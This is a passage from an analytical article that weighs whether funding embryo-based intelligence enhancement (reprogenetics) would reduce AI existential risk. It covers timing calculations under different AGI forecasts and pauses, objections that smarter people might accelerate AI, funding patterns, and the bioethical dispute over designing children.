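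He sets it out in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where "HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification. He argues that building an AGI that benefits people takes much more understanding than building one that harms them. Researchers also can't learn from a fatal first mistake, so they have to rely more on thinking and less on trial and error. He concludes that extra intelligence would do more to help people make AGI safe than to help them make it dangerous.

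Benson-Tilsen also uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "reversal test" to argue that making people more intelligent would probably reduce existential risk. He reasons that making people less intelligent probably would not reduce it, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest. He admits that this is not a proof, and in a sequel he gives a reason to doubt it: laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so a rapid change could weaken society's control over dangerous technology.

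He also hopes that enhancement could help even if alignment isn't solved. If people could expect human geniuses to cure diseases and create abundance, they would have less reason to gamble on AGI. This could start to help before any enhanced child grew up. But in his 2026 *FAQ* he says the effect is presumably not very large, since many AI developers may just want money, power or status.

### Whether the children would grow up in time

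A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's Effective Altruism Forum post *New cause area* objected that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen largely accepted the point, though he thought 15 to 20 years was possible because the mathematician John von Neumann was doing significant work by about age 20. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen says reprogenetics would be "almost totally useless" if AGI came within 15 years.

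He answers that nobody knows when AGI will come. In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), he imagines a plan that, once complete, prevents catastrophe. Finishing the plan ten years sooner helps only if AGI arrives during those ten years. If AGI comes before then, even the faster plan is too late, and if it comes afterwards, the slower plan would have worked too.

Benson-Tilsen's model gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year. The people who benefit from a method of amplifying intelligence make no research progress for the first 20 years after its invention. They then go through ten stages of research, each taking two years on average. Having the method in 10 years instead of 20 reduces existential risk by 3.2 percentage points, and having it in 5 instead of 10 reduces it by 2.3. He assumes that AGI would otherwise certainly be catastrophic and that the amplified researchers would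 very probably solve alignment within 50 years. In *New cause area* he calls some of the model's background assumptions "rather questionable".

A simpler calculation leaves out the research stages and allows for the possibility that enhanced researchers would remove only part of the risk. Let S(t) be the chance that AGI has not arrived after t years, T the number of years until the first enhanced researchers start work, and R the share of the risk they would remove. Speeding up the technology by d years then reduces existential risk by

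R × [S(T − d) − S(T)].

Kennedy, who gave the project $7,000, put R at about 50%. In his comment on Manifund, he guessed that sufficiently smart people would cut existential risk by that much if the technology worked and they came of age in time. Suppose the technology would be ready in 15 years without donors' help and the children need another 25 to become researchers, so T is 40. If donors speed up the technology by five years, the researchers start in year 35. With a 5% chance of AGI each year, S(35) is 0.95³⁵, or 16.61%, and S(40) is 12.85%. Multiplying the 3.76-point difference by R gives about 1.9 points.

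A 5% yearly chance of AGI implies a 50% chance that it arrives by about the middle of 2040. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a similar forecast from Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, which is higher than a steady 5% a year would imply. A curve that fits both of Erdil's figures, with a steady yearly chance after 2029, still gives a benefit of about 1.9 points.

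Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took the other side in that debate, thinks there is more than a 50% chance of AGI before 2029. Patel, who hosted the debate on his podcast, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). The table shows the benefit of the same five-year speed-up under different forecasts, both without a pause in AI development and with a 20-year pause starting now.

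| Even odds of AGI by | Yearly chance | Benefit without a pause | Benefit with a 20-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2049 | 3% | 2.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 2040 | 5% | 1.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 2033 | 10% | 0.5 points | 4.2 points |
| End of 2029 | 21% | 0.01 points | 1.1 points |

Without a pause, someone who expects AGI by 2030 has almost no reason to fund reprogenetics to reduce AI risk. A 20-year pause would make the benefit about a hundred times larger on the same forecast. Even if that person gave the pause only a 10% chance, the expected benefit would be about 0.12 points, nearly all of it from the case where the pause happens. Kokotajlo predicts that humans will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially.

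A longer pause can make the speed-up more or less valuable. At 5% a year, a 35-year pause would raise the benefit to about 11 points, because the faster researchers would start just as the danger returned. If the pause were certain to last 40 years, the benefit would fall to zero, because the slower researchers would also be ready in time.

The table assumes that a pause stops all progress towards AGI. Benson-Tilsen thinks governments could stop what he calls Red research, which uses huge data centres and large training runs, but probably not Blue research, which is theoretical work that people can do on ordinary computers. Ideas from Blue research would accumulate during a pause and could make AGI more likely afterwards. If they raised the yearly chance of AGI from 5% to 10%, the benefit with a 20-year pause would be 4.2 points instead of 5.2.

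In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen says getting a long-term solution one year sooner is worth as much as making a pause last one year longer. This is true if enhancement is the only solution available. But a longer pause would also give today's alignment researchers more time, so it is worth more to anyone who thinks those researchers might succeed.

The calculation depends heavily on what happens in the 2060s, which the published forecasts don't cover. Suppose someone gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving before 2040 and spreads the other 10% evenly over the following century. Without a pause, the five-year speed-up would be worth 0.25 points, more than twenty times the figure in the table's last row. The size of the long tail affects the result more than the median date, which for this person could still be 2030.

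Benson-Tilsen argues for a large probability that superintelligence will arrive late. He thinks current AI systems have mostly copied skills that humans worked out first, and lack much of the ability to produce new concepts. AI's rapid advance in mathematics during 2026 makes this view harder to defend, and helped persuade Patel to expect superintelligence much sooner. A donor can still assign some probability to later dates without sharing Benson-Tilsen's view of AI.

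The most likely date is also not necessarily the best one to plan for. The research organization Forethought recommends considering both the probability of each timeline and how much good a strategy could do if that timeline proved correct (*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, 2026). Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the philosopher Toby Ord, says Ord thinks uncertainty about timelines calls for a balanced portfolio. But Ord also considers work aimed at short timelines more neglected, which weakens Benson-Tilsen's claim that enhancement deserves money because so few people work on it.

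Some donors might prefer to fund adult enhancement, which would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an adult enhancement project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he expects adult methods to take decades too, because each experiment on a brain could take months or years and nobody yet knows which intervention would work.

### Whether smarter people would make AI safer

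A 50% reduction in risk is Kennedy's guess, and he had doubts about it. He expected most people interested in germline engineering to limit it to children predicted to be slightly smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He thought this limit was wise, because the genetic predictions may fail at extremes and harm a child. But he also worried that people that intelligent might not recognize the danger of AI. Kennedy wrote that Von Neumann was probably more intelligent than the founders of the AI safety field and might still have chosen to make AI more powerful.

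Benson-Tilsen discusses this problem in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which lists ways enhancement could increase existential risk. Blue research depends on difficult ideas, so very intelligent people could speed it up greatly, and governments would struggle to regulate it. Red research needs fewer such ideas but offers high pay and status, which could draw enhanced people into it. Persuading the public and passing laws take time and patience, so extra intelligence might not speed them up as much.

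Extra talent may also be harder to use in alignment than in AI development. AI developers can test many ideas at once and see quickly which ones work. Alignment researchers can't study the most important problems directly until AGI exists, and they need patience, humility and good judgment as well as high IQ. Even if enhanced people sped up both fields equally, AGI could arrive before the alignment problem was solved.

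One commenter on that essay supposed that their IQ was 145 and estimated that about 11 million people were smarter, yet almost none of them were trying to reduce AI risk. The commenter lowered the estimate after another reader questioned its assumptions, but the argument would hold even with several million. High intelligence alone does not seem to lead most people to work on AI safety. This is a problem for any plan that relies on smarter people choosing the right work, though they might still be useful to the alignment field if it recruited them.

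In the earlier essay, Benson-Tilsen replies that smarter AI developers might understand the danger better and stop. Developers might also lose morale if many people plainly more capable than them warned against AGI. He adds that if society steers its brightest people into dangerous work, fixing society is itself a hard problem that needs more intelligence. But the dangerous work could advance while enhanced people were trying to fix society. He sometimes doubts the sincerity of people who raise this objection, since few of them are working on that social problem, but their motives don't affect whether they are right.

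In 2008, the bioethicist Julian Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson argued that cognitive enhancement could make it easier for a small number of malicious people to cause enormous harm, and that research on moral enhancement was therefore urgent. A commenter on *New cause area* proposed making subsidized cognitive enhancement conditional on moral enhancement, but acknowledged that it would be hard to decide who defines moral improvement. Kennedy preferred to check only that a future child was unlikely to be unusually cruel or domineering, but he understood that genetic predictors of personality were not very good.

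If enhanced people remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, every benefit in the timing table shrinks by four-fifths. If they increase the risk overall, R is negative and speeding up the technology does harm.

### Small donations and embryo-editing companies

A speed-up of five years would be expensive. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a reply apparently by Benson-Tilsen suggests that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong reprogenetics technically possible within 5 to 10 years. The project's $106,502 from Manifund is about 0.05% of the lower figure. If $200 million bought the five-year speed-up, and each dollar contributed equally, the Manifund donations would reduce existential risk by about one part in 100,000 on the 5% forecast. For someone who cares about the whole future of humanity, that would be very good value for money. But the estimate multiplies several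 guesses, and nobody has shown that the project can speed up the science at all.

Companies might also do the work anyway. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics, a New York startup led by Cathy Tie, wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. The company has been testing its technology on cells. Benson-Tilsen says in the *FAQ* that reducing disease and increasing intelligence require almost the same technology, with different genes as targets. If so, Origin's investors could pay for some of the progress he wants, whatever they think about AGI.

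But correcting one harmful gene is much easier than changing the many variants that each have a small effect on intelligence. Benson-Tilsen thinks companies and universities neglect the difficult technology needed to get from one to the other, partly because it is speculative and partly because universities avoid controversy. The project's best use of a small donation may therefore be to get other people to work on that technology. Its report on chromosome selection is one attempt to do this, but the report's value depends on whether a laboratory or funder acts on it.

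### The ethical dispute

Embryos cannot consent to changes in their genes, and a mistake could affect their descendants too. Benson-Tilsen argues that reprogenetics probably doesn't require a full trial of its effect on intelligence before people use it, because studies of living people already show which variants matter. He says researchers can mostly test the stem cell methods in animals. But neither kind of evidence can show how a child with an unusually large number of favourable variants would develop.

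Caution could also delay the technology until it is too late. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* expected that no one would attempt larger changes until a lightly modified generation had reached adulthood without serious problems. The commenter guessed, admittedly roughly, that strong enhancement was about 50 years away. If waiting for that generation added 20 years to the timing example, the benefit at a 5% yearly chance would fall from 1.9 points to about 0.7. Donors who want enhanced researchers before AGI therefore have a reason to favour less cautious testing, but the children would bear the risk.

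Bioethicists disagree, for reasons that don't depend on AI, about whether parents should choose such traits even when the methods are safe. In 2001 Savulescu argued that parents using IVF should select the embryo likely to have the best life, and should consider genes for traits such as intelligence even if this increased social inequality. In his 2007 book *The Case against Perfection*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel objected that designing children expresses a desire for mastery and makes parents less willing to accept a child as a gift.

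Sandel's objection is more pressing when the reason for enhancement is AI risk, because adults then have a particular job in mind for the child. Kennedy suspected that it might be unethical to exert a lot of control over a child's personality for such instrumental reasons. Benson-Tilsen also warns that parents who use the technology might try to enlist their children in their own causes. An enhanced child would have no obligation to work on alignment.

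Benson-Tilsen concedes that a few rich people would benefit from the technology first, but he expects it to become affordable for many others, perhaps cheaper than IVF is now. He thinks wide access would help most people restrain a reckless minority. He also rejects reserving the technology for people with good values, which he considers impractical and ethically fraught. Open access is a fairer policy, but it means he can't rely on choosing parents whose children would be especially likely to make AI safer.

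Another commenter on *New cause area* said the forum had already discussed the subject more than enough, and that talk of eugenics could make it less welcoming. The project's essays answer the charge of eugenics by defending individual liberty and human diversity. Letting parents choose would avoid the state coercion of earlier eugenics programmes, but social pressure could still narrow their choices, especially if most parents selected for the same traits.

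### What the funding shows about funders' beliefs

The donors who commented on Manifund gave different reasons. Kennedy hoped for a pause in AI development and wanted a plan for what came after it, while Nesic saw enhancement as the main route to a good future if AGI took a long time or never came. Another donor could have given for the health benefits, or because they trusted Benson-Tilsen. The donor of the $75,000 left no explanation, so most of the money raised by January 2026 is not evidence of any donor's AGI forecast.

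The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are also hard to interpret, because one enthusiastic Recommender can be enough to win a grant even if others object, as at least two did in Ovelle Bio's case. The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds, with about a tenth each for human enhancement, climate change, and animal welfare. The equal budgets suggest that the organizers wanted to try several new causes, but they don't show how Tallinn ranks enhancement against other ways of reducing AI risk.

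Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. Benson-Tilsen says several funders have told him that AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to matter, and he suspects they haven't thought through the numbers. In the timing example, a funder who sees a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years would expect a benefit of about 0.4 points without a pause, while one who sees a 40% chance would expect about 2.5. Either funder might still refuse because they doubt the science, object to the ethics or think another project would do more with the money.
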